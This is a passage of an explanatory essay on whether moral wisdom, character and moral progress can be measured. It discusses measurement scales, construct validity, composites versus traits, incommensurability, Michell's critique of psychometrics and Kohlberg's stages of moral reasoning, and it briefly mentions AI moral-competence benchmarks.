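# Can moral wisdom and moral progress be measured?

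## What would it mean to measure moral wisdom?

Measuring morality means trying to put numbers, or at least an order, on moral qualities. These include how well a person reasons about right and wrong, how wisely they decide, how good their character is, whether a society has improved and, more recently, how well an AI model handles moral questions. Psychologists work mostly with questionnaires, interviews and records of behaviour. Social scientists use statistics on matters such as violence and legal rights, and AI researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Philosophers have supplied many of the definitions and raised many of the doubts about measuring morality.

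Swartwood's *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?* describes a parent, call her Dana, who learns that her spouse arranged with an admissions-test coach to have their daughter's score raised. The daughter has just got into her first-choice college and is thrilled. The spouse doesn't know that Dana knows. Suppose Dana asks two friends for advice. Ruth talks for an hour about the daughter's interests, the spouse's legal exposure, the applicant who lost a place and what a secret does to a marriage, then advises Dana to say nothing until the daughter has graduated. Paul asks two questions and tells Dana to talk to her spouse that evening, before anyone accepts the place. Most people will have a view on which friend is wiser, and some will think one is much wiser than the other.

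A researcher could score several different things here, and they often go by similar names. One is moral reasoning, meaning the considerations each friend gave and how they weighed them, which the transcript of the two conversations records. Ruth would probably score higher on that. Another is practical wisdom (Aristotle's phronesis), the understanding that lets a person reliably decide well how to act, all things considered, in particular situations. A score for practical wisdom would depend less on the length of the transcript than on whether the advice was good, in this case and in many others. Swartwood contrasts practical wisdom with what a lawyer would offer. The lawyer aims only to keep the client out of trouble, while Dana has to decide how much that aim should count against her child's good, loyalty to her spouse and fairness to other families.

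Moral character is a person's lasting tendencies to think, feel and act well or badly. Paul might give excellent advice and still be someone who would have paid the coach himself. Philosophers disagree about whether a truly wise person could be like that. As Swartwood notes, one influential view holds that a wise person's grasp of what to do includes the motivation to do it, while others think someone could have the knowledge without the character to act on it. A researcher who uses a wisdom score to predict conduct has taken a side in this dispute, perhaps without realizing it.

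Moral progress is change for the better in a society's moral beliefs, practices or institutions. A yearly count of admissions frauds would show change, but someone would still have to argue that the change was for the better. Dana might also put her question to a chatbot. People who test such systems want to know whether they have moral competence, which means giving acceptable answers because of the morally relevant considerations and not for some other reason.

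### How much wiser?

"Wiser" and "a good deal wiser" are different kinds of claim and need different kinds of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946), gives the standard classification of scales. Stevens was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it would mean to add sensations together. One could make the same objection about wisdom, since nobody knows how to add one person's wisdom to another's. Stevens replied that addition is only one way to measure. He defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and the useful question is which relations among the things those rules preserve.

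Nominal scales are at the bottom, and their numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. The other three types of scale matter more for moral claims.

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Rescaling that does no harm | Claim it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | "Paul is wiser than Ruth" |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | "Ruth improved as much as Paul" |
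| Ratio | Order, equal differences and a true zero | x′ = ax, with a positive | "Paul is twice as good as Ruth" |

If a wisdom test only ranks people, its scores can't show whether two people improved equally. Suppose Ruth and Paul take an ethics course, and Ruth's score on such a test rises from 20 to 30 while Paul's rises from 60 to 70. Both gained ten points. But squaring positive scores keeps them in the same order, so the squared scores rank people equally well. On that scale, Ruth goes from 400 to 900 and Paul from 3,600 to 4,900, so Paul gains more than twice as much as Ruth.

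Averages have the same weakness. Three people who each score 4 have a higher average than three who score 1, 1 and 9 (4 against about 3.7). Squaring the scores puts the second group ahead, about 27.7 to 16. The median, the score of the person in the middle, is higher for the first group both times, which is why Stevens allowed medians on ordinal scales and was wary of means. He thought most scales in use in psychology were ordinal, but he admitted that averaging ordinal scores often gives fruitful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing it.

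Saying that one person is twice as good as another requires a scale with a true zero. The zero of an interval scale is arbitrary, like the zero on a Celsius thermometer, so we can add 100 to every score. Scores of 40 and 80 then become 140 and 180, and the second is no longer double the first. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes the simplest possible measure, a single question answered on a scale from 0 (completely immoral) to 100 (morally perfect). Labeling the lowest answer 0 doesn't make it a true zero, and nobody has shown that a person who scores 80 has twice the goodness of a person who scores 40.

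In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use this scheme to guide statistical work ignore both the original criticisms and decades of later developments in data analysis. That is a fair warning against treating the table as a rulebook for calculations, but it doesn't show that wisdom has a zero point. If two virtues conflict and have no common unit, some pairs of people may not even have a ranking.

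### Would the score be about wisdom?

Even if the scale is good enough for the claim, we still need to know whether measuring again would give the same number and whether that number reflects wisdom.

The first of these is reliability, which the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes as the consistency of measurements over repeated testing. It adds that subjective scoring always leaves some error. If one rater gives Ruth's transcript 8 out of 10 for wisdom and another gives it 3, the measure is unreliable. Raters can disagree about quite concrete behaviour too. Sun and Schwitzgebel discuss studies in which participants wear a recorder that captures snippets of their day, and coders listen for acts such as offering help or being condescending. Even with three or four coders per person, agreement is often only modest.

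Raters can also agree and both be wrong. If both give high marks for long answers, Ruth's score will be repeatable but will mostly measure the length of her answers.

Moral wisdom is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from answers or behaviour. A test of moral wisdom has construct validity to the degree that evidence and theory support reading its scores as a measure of that quality. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two main threats to construct validity. A test can be too narrow, as a wisdom test would be if every question were about telling the truth. Its scores can also depend on something other than wisdom. Someone who met the same dilemma in a philosophy class last year may do well from familiarity, and someone with a small vocabulary may do badly for reasons unrelated to judgment.

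Researchers look for several kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. If people score high on an honesty questionnaire, their friends should also call them honest. Discriminant validity is lack of agreement with measures of different constructs. If the questionnaire tracks sociability just as closely, it is probably measuring how likeable people are or want to seem. The most direct check is against a criterion, an independent sign of success. For the honesty questionnaire, that might be whether people hand back extra change when a cashier makes a mistake.

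### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The Concept of Validity* (2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and differences in temperature move the mercury. For a wisdom test to be valid, wisdom would have to exist, and differences in people's wisdom would have to cause the differences in their scores. A correlation between the scores and age or education would not be enough. Borsboom and colleagues think validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores, instead of looking for correlations with other attributes as it usually does.

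Messick's account is looser and, in practice, much more influential. He treats validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they take because of them. This judgment is always a matter of degree, and it concerns the meaning of the scores, not the test itself. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's reference work, similarly ties validity to the proposed use. The same wisdom score might be good enough for comparing two large groups in a study but useless for choosing a marriage counsellor, so each use needs its own defence. Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence. Critics object that this confuses what a score means with whether anyone ought to act on it.

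Operationalism would avoid the argument by defining wisdom as whatever the wisdom test records. On this view, which Borsboom discusses in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, a concept has no meaning beyond the procedure for measuring it. But then nobody could ever complain that a wisdom test had missed wisdom. Messick rejects the view as well. Alternatively, a concept could get its meaning from the laws that connect it to other concepts, as "mass" arguably does in physics. Borsboom says that psychology rarely has such a network of laws, and that what it has is closer to "nomological sketchwork" (nomos is Greek for law). His example was intelligence, and theories of wisdom are surely no tighter.

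For moral measures, the two accounts disagree about missing evidence. If there are no moral facts, or no such attribute as wisdom, then a test of wisdom is invalid under the 2004 definition, however strong its correlations. Messick requires no single form of evidence. He accepts that researchers must sometimes do without a criterion, for instance when the available one is unreliable or contaminated, as long as the convergent and discriminant evidence is defensible and the overall argument is compelling. This allowance is the best basis for defending moral measurement. Sun and Schwitzgebel use both accounts, which seems right. The first question is whether there is anything to measure, and the second is whether a rough measure of it is good enough for the purpose.

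### Traits and composites

The attribute must exist, but it doesn't have to be a single thing inside Paul that makes him good. It could be one, such as a compassionate disposition. If Paul has that disposition, it leads him to comfort a colleague and to give money to a stranger, and the two acts go together because they have a common cause. Psychologists call a variable that causes its own signs a reflective variable.

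Socio-economic status, by contrast, is a formative variable, or composite, which means that it combines its parts but doesn't cause them. Researchers usually construct it from income, education, occupational prestige and wealth. A pay rise increases a person's status, but a rise in status need not change every part. For example, inheriting a house raises a person's status without giving them a degree.

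Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that overall moral goodness could also be a composite, in which case compassion, fairness and loyalty could all belong to it without correlating with one another. If researchers found that honest people are not especially kind, that would be evidence against a trait that produces both honesty and kindness, but not against a composite. It therefore would not show that there is no such thing as being a good person overall. Even situationism, the view that circumstances rather than stable traits explain how people behave, is compatible with a composite that adds up what a person does.

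Composites are easy to construct, but they support fewer inferences than traits do. With a trait, a researcher who has seen several compassionate acts may reasonably expect others that nobody recorded. A composite gives no information about the parts that weren't measured, so someone who scores high on compassion may be a liar. Somebody also has to choose the weights, which can change who ranks higher. If Ruth scores 9 for compassion and 3 for honesty, and Paul scores 5 and 6, Ruth leads by 12 to 11 when the two count equally, but Paul leads by 17 to 15 when honesty counts double. Correlations can't show which weighting is correct.

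Builders of AI tests also have to choose whether to treat an ability as a composite or a single whole. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2% treated the ability under test as a composite and 36.5% as a single whole. Where the articles gave a definition, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, including ones for code, but the reviewers mention alignment as a category where targets such as "harmlessness" are frequently contested. They recommend scoring each part of a composite separately, which is also good advice for tests of people.

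### What to check the score against

Skill is easy to measure in chess because the Elo scale rates players from their tournament results. Researchers can test any other proposed measure of skill against these ratings. Swartwood reports that success in recall tasks correlates weakly at best with expert play. Picking the best move in a given position correlates much better. Researchers could tell which measure was better because everyone agrees on who won each game.

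Most psychological traits have no objective score, but researchers can still measure them. Extraversion shows in how people behave around others, and self-ratings, friends' ratings and observed behaviour agree fairly well. Well-being is the closest comparison to morality because it is also broad, value-laden and long disputed by philosophers. Yet Sun and Schwitzgebel report that questionnaires built on rival theories of well-being tend to give similar answers, so the dispute interferes with measurement less than one would expect. They think morality is harder to measure because people have more reason to misreport it and because rival moral views can lead to opposite verdicts. For example, activists on opposite sides of the abortion debate may each regard their own activism as highly moral and the other side's as wrong.

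To check a wisdom test on Ruth and Paul, a researcher would need to know which of them advised Dana better, and that is itself a moral judgment. The researcher could instead wait to see whether the marriage lasts and the daughter does well, but that assumes those outcomes are what matter and ignores the applicant who lost a place. A panel of wise judges could decide, but Swartwood and Tiberius observe in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom* that one has to identify the wise before asking them. Popular agreement is also a weak guide, since people once widely accepted slavery.

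All these substitutes are subject to David Hume's point that no set of facts about how things are entails a conclusion about how they ought to be, unless someone adds a premise about what matters. Swartwood and Tiberius still hope that there are observable marks of wisdom researchers could use, but they deny that data alone could pick out the right ones. Swartwood, writing alone, doubts that anyone will ever write down what counts as success in decisions like Dana's. On either view, a moral score depends on a moral premise, and a reader who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the score, however closely the raters agree.

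## Does moral goodness come in amounts?

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much happiness and suffering they cause, gave the most confident yes. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (Bentham, 1789) lists seven dimensions on which a pleasure or pain can be greater or smaller. Four describe the feeling itself: its intensity, duration, certainty and how soon it comes. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind won't. Extent is the number of people who feel the pleasure or pain.

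To judge an act, Bentham starts with one person it affects. He adds up the pleasures it gives that person, at once and later, and subtracts the pains. Then he does the same for everyone else and totals the results. In Dana's case, the daughter's joy goes on one side, and the disappointment of the applicant who lost a place goes on the other. Bentham didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision. He thought of it as an ideal that ordinary judgments approach, and he claimed that people already follow it when they see their own interests clearly. For example, a buyer pays more for land he will get sooner, more surely or for longer. But Bentham admitted that no buyer considers how intense the pleasures of owning the land will be, because that depends on what each owner does with it. This is a serious gap, because we can measure duration in hours and count the people affected, but we have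 no unit for intensity.

Bentham also tried to measure people. He thought a person's goodness or badness lies in their disposition, which he called "a kind of fictitious entity". A disposition is good to the degree that social motives, such as goodwill and love of reputation, move the person. Because he was writing about criminal law, Bentham gave rules only for the bad end of the scale. If two people face the same temptation, the one who does what looks more harmful has the worse disposition, so murdering for a guinea is worse than stealing one. If the harm is the same, the person who gave in to the weaker temptation is worse, so killing for sport is worse than killing for revenge. He worded these rules as proportions, but his examples only rank people. Without units for harm and temptation, the rules can't rank someone who did more harm under a stronger temptation against someone who did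 less harm under a weaker one.

In *The Nature, Purposes, and General Methods of Measurements of Educational Products* (1918), the psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote, "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount." He was writing about school tests, and he also warned that "a vast output of mediocre tests" would hurt the science more than opposition or neglect. Taken literally, his claim about amounts is false, because marriages exist but no couple is married in some amount. So we need a separate reason to think that goodness comes in amounts.

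The best reason to think that moral goodness comes in amounts is how people talk. Almost everyone says that one friend is kinder than another or that somebody has become a better person, and it's hard to believe that all such remarks are mistaken. But comparisons like "kinder than" and "wiser than" require only an order, not amounts, and that order can leave some pairs of people unranked.

### Is virtue all or nothing?

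The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, denied that virtue has degrees. They held that a person either has it completely or lacks it completely, just as a stick is either straight or crooked. Plutarch, a critic of the school, reports that they also compared people without virtue to drowning men, since a man an arm's length below the surface is drowning just as much as one who has sunk to the bottom. On this view, Ruth and Paul almost certainly both lack virtue, and neither lacks it more than the other.

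The Stoics denied that virtue comes in amounts because they thought of it as a kind of knowledge that holds up in every situation. On this view, someone who keeps every promise but would break one for a large enough bribe has no honesty, rather than 95% of it, even if nobody has offered him the bribe yet. The theory's weakness is that it puts a petty liar and a mass murderer in the same class. The Stoics softened this by allowing that people can make progress towards virtue, and Seneca sorted those who were making progress into three grades. A researcher could try to measure that progress. The Stoics would deny that the result was an amount of virtue, but it would serve most of the purposes for which people want a moral score, such as deciding whom to trust.

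Aristotle's account of virtue causes a different problem for measurement. The *Nicomachean Ethics* describes a virtue as a settled state that hits a mean between too much and too little. A brave person feels fear, but at the right times, about the right things and to the right degree. The mean also varies from person to person, just as the wrestler Milo needs more food than a beginner. If this is right, doing more of something often doesn't show more virtue. Suppose one parent gives nothing to charity, another gives a tenth of their income, and a third gives everything and leaves the children hungry. A questionnaire that measures generosity by the amount given would rate the third parent highest, even though that parent gives too much.

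A researcher could instead record how far each person is from the mean. But Aristotle says there are many ways to miss the mean and only one way to hit it. If one person gets angry too late and another gets angry at the wrong person, it's unclear which missed by more. Aristotle still speaks of people as more or less just and brave. He also says we don't blame someone who misses by a little, and that it isn't easy to say how large a miss deserves blame.

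Modern virtue ethicists tend to keep the idea that virtue comes in degrees and add a threshold for counting as virtuous. Christine Swanton, in *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View* (2003), counts a trait as a virtue if it disposes someone to respond in an excellent or good enough way to whatever the virtue concerns. Daniel Russell, in *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues* (2009), argues that a person can be virtuous enough to count as virtuous while others are more so. Explaining what makes someone more virtuous then requires an ideal model of virtue, which no actual person has to match. Tallness works similarly. For most purposes a person is either tall or not, yet height varies continuously, and we can measure it in units with a ruler. So a threshold for virtue is compatible with virtue coming in amounts, but doesn't show that it does.

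### No common unit

Even if honesty and compassion each come in degrees, someone who wants an overall score still has to combine them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes values as incommensurable when they "lack a common measure," and adds that philosophers use the term for a jumble of loosely related ideas. One of these is that the values share no unit. Incomparability is stronger and means that two things can't be ranked at all. Sun and Schwitzgebel observe that a $20 bill is worth exactly two $10 bills. They then describe Tara, who is stingy but fair, and Nicholle, who is generous but plays favourites. There is no exchange rate for working out how much fairness makes up for stinginess.

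Perhaps Tara and Nicholle are simply equal. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule this out. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits it to Ronald de Sousa and illustrates it with a choice between careers in law and philosophy. For Tara and Nicholle it goes like this:

1. Tara is neither better nor worse than Nicholle.
2. Tara-plus, who is just like Tara but tips waiters slightly more, is better than Tara.
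3. Tara-plus is not better than Nicholle.
4. If Tara and Nicholle were equally good, anyone better than Tara would be better than Nicholle. Tara-plus is a counterexample, so they are not equally good.

None of "better," "worse" and "equally good" is then true of the pair. An obvious objection is that one of the two women is better, or they are exactly equal, and we just can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You can judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It would be odd to insist that you're wrong about how the drinks taste to you.

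Nobody has that kind of authority about who is the better person. Chang's other case is closer to moral comparison. A hiring committee has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither shows more talent. She says the committee has positive evidence for its verdict, and that anyone who thinks it is mistaken has to explain why careful judges keep making the same mistake. This seems persuasive for published work. But hardly anyone knows another person's moral life as thoroughly as that committee knows the papers, so ignorance is a more serious rival explanation when we conclude that neither of two people is morally better.

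Another version of the argument doesn't rely on any particular verdict. Suppose we compare a legal career with a philosophical one and vary only the legal salary. The legal career is better if the salary is high enough and worse if it is low enough. Suppose also that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career must be neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equal there, because fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

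Most philosophers who accept the argument conclude that such things are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par." Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo aren't equally creative, but neither is more creative than the other. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor she names Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. It's hard to believe that a small change in one respect could make two such different artists incomparable when they were comparable before. If it can't, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

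This looks a lot like the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain at a time seems to show that a single grain is a heap. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, objects that the small-improvement argument gives us no way to tell incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, in which case it is neither true nor false that Tara is better. Chang replies that an argument can have the form of the heap puzzle and still be sound. She also suggests that "comparable" isn't vague, since things are either comparable or not, although she admits this may not settle the matter.

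For measurement, whether the ignorance view is right matters more than which of the other views is. If we're only ignorant, a better test might find the answer. But if Tara and Nicholle are on a par, incomparable or a borderline case, a score that puts one of them a point ahead shows a difference that isn't there, and a better test wouldn't help.

### Three people and three virtues

Suppose researchers have scored three people on compassion, fairness and honesty, each out of 10, and want an overall total for each person. A higher score means the person comes closer to what the virtue requires.

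| Person | Compassion | Fairness | Honesty | Total, equal weights | Total, honesty doubled | Total, honesty scale stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 5 | 22 | 27 | 22 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 | 30 | 24 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

With equal weights, A beats B by 22 to 21. If honesty counts double, B wins by 30 to 27. If honesty gets weight *w* and the other two virtues get weight 1, A's total is 17 + 5*w* and B's is 12 + 9*w*, so B wins whenever *w* is greater than 1.25.

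Using equal weights doesn't solve the problem. The last column keeps the weights equal but stretches the top of the honesty scale, so that B's 9 becomes 12 while A's 5 and C's 4 don't change. The honesty ranking is still B, A, C. If the honesty scores record only order, the new numbers are as good as the old ones, but B now wins by 24 to 22. "Equal weights" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone shows that a step on the honesty scale is the same size as a step on the compassion scale.

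C, however, scores below both A and B on every virtue, so no set of positive weights can put C ahead of either. Stretching the scales doesn't change this, as long as each scale keeps its order. The result is a partial order in which A and B both rank above C but are not ranked against each other.

Chang discusses a rule of this kind, the Pareto rule, which says that one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If we have only this rule, A and B are incomparable. She thinks parity is possible only where one consideration can be balanced against another, and people seem to balance virtues when they forgive a friend's bluntness because the friend is kind. So A and B may well be on a par. Calling them tied would be a mistake, because then even the smallest improvement in A would make it better than B.

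The partial order leaves out any virtue that nobody scored, so C might be far braver than A and B. But the more virtues researchers include, the less often one person leads on all of them. If virtues were unrelated and no two scores were the same, one member of a random pair would lead on all three about a quarter of the time. With ten virtues, this would happen in about one in 500 pairs. It would happen more often if the virtues tended to go together.

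### Has anyone tested for quantity?

Psychologists routinely add and average scores like these, but Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks most of them have never justified doing so. Psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, depends on the hypothesis that some psychological attributes are quantitative. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), Michell argues that psychometricians accepted this hypothesis without seriously testing it and then failed to notice that they hadn't, a combination he calls a pathology of science. He says they could overlook the problem because they had adopted an anomalous definition of measurement, descended from Stevens's, which counts assigning numerals by a rule as measuring. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he adds that psychometricians hardly recognise that the hypothesis exists.

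Researchers can test whether honesty comes in amounts by using additive conjoint measurement, which doesn't require them to add one person's honesty directly to another's. Suppose they record how often Paul, Ruth and Dana return extra change when the cashier's mistake is $1, $10 or $100. Paul returns $10 at least as often as Ruth returns $1. If honesty and temptation are quantities that combine by addition, Paul's lead over Ruth in honesty must be at least as large as the extra temptation of $10 over $1. Ruth also returns $100 at least as often as Dana returns $10, so her lead over Dana must be at least as large as the extra temptation of $100 over $10. Adding the two leads implies that Paul should return $100 at least as often as Dana returns $1. If he doesn't, no numbers for honesty and temptation that combine by addition will fit the data. This requirement is called double cancellation,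 and an attribute that only has an order can fail it.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological*, accept that Michell's arguments apply to classical test theory, the older approach that treats a score as a true value plus error. They say the arguments are largely irrelevant to item response theory, which models the probability that a person will answer an item in a certain way. In the simplest of these models, the log-odds of passing an item equal the person's level of the trait minus the item's difficulty. On their account, psychometricians use probabilities because real answers contain error, not because critical inquiry has broken down. They also argue that nobody can separately test whether a trait is quantitative. When a model doesn't fit, the trait may not be quantitative, or the items may be measuring several traits at once.

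In his rejoinder, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell says that his charge is against psychometricians and not against their models. He argues that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. That seems a fair answer, since the existence of a model that could reveal a failure doesn't show that people look for one. But *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a commentary on Michell's argument, points out that any psychological measure will fail an exact version of his test if there are enough data, because no behaviour depends on one trait alone. Researchers would have to decide how large a deviation to accept.

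The dispute continues. *Is Measurement in the Social Sciences Doomed?* (2022) reports that some people concede current measures may not be strictly quantitative but hope future ones will be. It adds that Michell's later work gives reasons to doubt this too. For moral measures, Michell is right about who has the burden of proof. His objection undermines averages and claims about how much better one person is than another, but not rankings, so A and B still rank above C.

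### Value judgments in the statistics

If a moral questionnaire passed every test of quantity, the next step would be construct validation, usually through correlations with other measures. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) examine how researchers do this for well-being. They think the method is sound in theory but call the way researchers practice it "theory avoidant," because researchers rely on statistics to settle questions that are partly about what is good.

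One of their examples is the PANAS, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and shortened it using factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of answers that vary together. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. No theory of well-being would justify that list, but the factor analysis could not reveal this problem.

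The other example compares questions about how satisfied people are with their lives with questions about their feelings. Answers to the first kind correlate more strongly with material prosperity, while answers to the second correlate more strongly with whether people were treated with respect, had friends to count on or learned something new. Some researchers have preferred the satisfaction questions because they track things like income and good governance better. But that is a reason to prefer them only if those things matter more for well-being, which correlations can't show. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to defend a measure's "normative validity", which is how well it reflects what is important about the thing it measures.

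The same thing could easily happen with moral character. One reliable questionnaire might give most weight to loyalty, and another to fairness towards strangers. The loyalty questionnaire will probably agree better with friends' ratings, and a researcher might choose it for that reason. But friends benefit from loyalty, and the researcher would have got different ratings by asking strangers who lost out to somebody's friends.

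Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, argues that science should keep claims that involve values and develop principles for using them. She calls these "mixed claims", meaning empirical generalisations about things whose definition rests on a normative standard. "Ethics courses make people more generous" would be one. Researchers who use a moral score should at least state the standard behind it.

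Philosophers have taken this debate furthest in the case of well-being. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, ask whether construct validation can answer someone who doubts that questionnaires measure well-being at all. They leave Michell's objection aside and adopt Stevens's broad definition of measurement. Their answer depends on the reason for the doubt. Construct validation adjusts the questionnaire and the theory to each other, so it can build confidence only if the theory is open to revision. For example, on one theory students might flourish by developing their talents, while on a rival theory well-being consists of pleasant feelings. If the questionnaire based on feelings correlates better with income, social life and life satisfaction, the logic of construct validation favours the second theory.

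Many moral philosophers would reject that inference. They think that argument and thought experiments, not survey data, decide what well-being is. Lange and Grünbaum call this view methodological non-naturalism, and they find that construct validation can answer it only by assuming it is false. Validation works if data can revise the theory of well-being, but this seems to neglect the fact that well-being is a value. Shielding the theory from data avoids that problem but leaves the sceptic unanswered.

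The dilemma is worse for morality. Suppose a large survey found that honest people are lonelier than others, less popular and no more generous. Most people would conclude that virtue can have drawbacks, as they had suspected, and few would conclude that honesty isn't a virtue. Non-naturalists can still use moral measures, because someone who is confident of one theory may welcome a scale built on it, as Lange and Grünbaum note about well-being. People who hold another theory will then need another scale.

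### Clear extremes, and what a utilitarian can add

Sun and Schwitzgebel list commensurability among the requirements for an overall moral score, and they take the moderate view that rough comparisons are possible even where exact ones aren't. Nobody can weigh health exactly against money, but most people would accept a scratched finger for a million dollars. Likewise, Stalin was clearly morally worse than Martin Luther King, even if Stalin had some virtues and King had some vices.

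That last clause shows that a ranking like the one that puts C at the bottom isn't enough. If Stalin was better than King in even one respect, some set of positive weights puts him ahead. We can rank the two men only because no reasonable person would use those weights. So rough comparison depends on limits to the weights as well as on the scores. The limits can be wide for Stalin and King but have to be narrow for A and B. If everyone agreed on the scales and that honesty counts for between half and 1.2 times as much as each of the other virtues, A would be ahead of B throughout the range. If the range ran from 1 to 2, the ranking would depend on the exact weight chosen. Researchers could report the range of weights over which a ranking holds, which would be more informative than a single total.

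If happiness and suffering are all that ultimately matter, as utilitarians believe, the weights aren't a matter of taste. Honesty and compassion count for whatever difference they make to people's happiness, so there is a fact about whether A or B does more good and by how much. This requires the large assumption that one person's happiness can be weighed against another's. Chang notes that economists widely denied this from the 1930s onwards, and without it the utilitarian has only the Pareto rule.

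Even with that assumption, finding the amount may be hopeless. Sun and Schwitzgebel borrow an example from the TV comedy *The Good Place*, in which a man loses four moral points for giving his grandmother a dozen roses, because exploited workers picked the flowers, growers used toxic pesticides, and the profits went to a racist billionaire. The consequences of any act spread in this way, perhaps without end. A utilitarian can accept that nobody will ever work out the total and still believe it exists.

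It also wouldn't obviously be a total of the man's goodness. Bentham judged a person's disposition by the harm the person thought an act was likely to cause. On that test, the roses might count against the act but hardly against the grandson, who thought he was being kind.

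## Do tests of moral reasoning track moral development?

The tests that psychologists have used longest in this field score the reasoning behind people's moral decisions. The scores don't depend on what people do, and depend little on what they decide. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who began this work in the 1950s, thought that moral reasoning develops in a fixed order, much as a child's grasp of number does. If he was right, researchers could check a test against people's development, which they can observe, without first agreeing on who is wise.

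### Heinz and the six stages

In Kohlberg's best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half the price, and the druggist won't sell it for less or let him pay the rest later. In the Moral Judgment Interview, the interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, and then keeps asking why. Further questions include whether a husband has a duty to steal for his wife, whether it matters if he doesn't love her, and whether he should steal for a stranger. A full interview covers three such stories.

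Saying yes or no earns nothing. A trained scorer compares each reason with sample answers in a manual and assigns it to a stage.

| Stage | What counts | A reason for Heinz to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power and punishment | He'll be in trouble if he lets her die |
| 2 | Mutual self-interest | He needs her, and she'd do the same for him |
| 3 | Personal relationships | A good husband would do it |
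| 4 | The good of society as a whole | Marriage is a duty that society depends on |
| 5 | The social contract and overall utility | Nobody would agree to property laws that cost people their lives |
| 6 | Universal principles of justice | Anyone who might turn out to be the wife, the husband or the druggist would put her life first |

Kohlberg called Stages 1 and 2 preconventional. At the conventional stages, 3 and 4, people reason as members of a group with shared rules. At the postconventional stages, 5 and 6, they judge those rules by principles that any society ought to follow. The interview score is an average of the stages a person uses, multiplied by 100, so someone who reasons half at Stage 3 and half at Stage 4 gets 350. Averaging assumes that the stages are equally spaced, which nobody has shown.

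A stage is supposed to describe the structure of someone's reasoning and leave its content open. A person at Stage 4, for example, could just as well say that Heinz mustn't steal, because nobody would be safe if desperate people could ignore the law. In *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment*, a dissertation that reviews the early disputes, Kunka (1985) notes that even some researchers in Kohlberg's tradition doubted that structure and content were separate. It is hard to think of a good postconventional argument for putting the druggist's property ahead of the woman's life.

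Kohlberg's core sample was 72 boys (Crain, 1985, *Theories of Development*). *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and Lieberman, 1983) reported on 58 boys interviewed every three or four years for two decades, starting at age 10, 13 or 16. None of them skipped a stage. Scores fell between one interview and the next in only about 4% of cases, which is less than measurement error alone could explain. The interview was also unusually reliable for a psychological measure. Two scorers' results correlated at 0.98 on one form of it, and repeating it within a few weeks gave correlations of 0.96 or more.

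However, Kunka recounts that the team's earlier analysis of the same sample had found people slipping back to lower stages, and that Kohlberg's group then revised the scoring system considerably. The revision lowered scores at the top. The new system dropped Stage 6 for lack of people who reached it, and the few who reached Stage 5 still relied heavily on Stage 4 reasoning. So the evidence that people move through the stages in order is good from Stage 1 to Stage 4 and thin after that. Kohlberg also held that each moral stage requires a matching advance in logical thinking, but researchers found no evidence that people at Stage 5 were better at formal logic than those at Stage 4.

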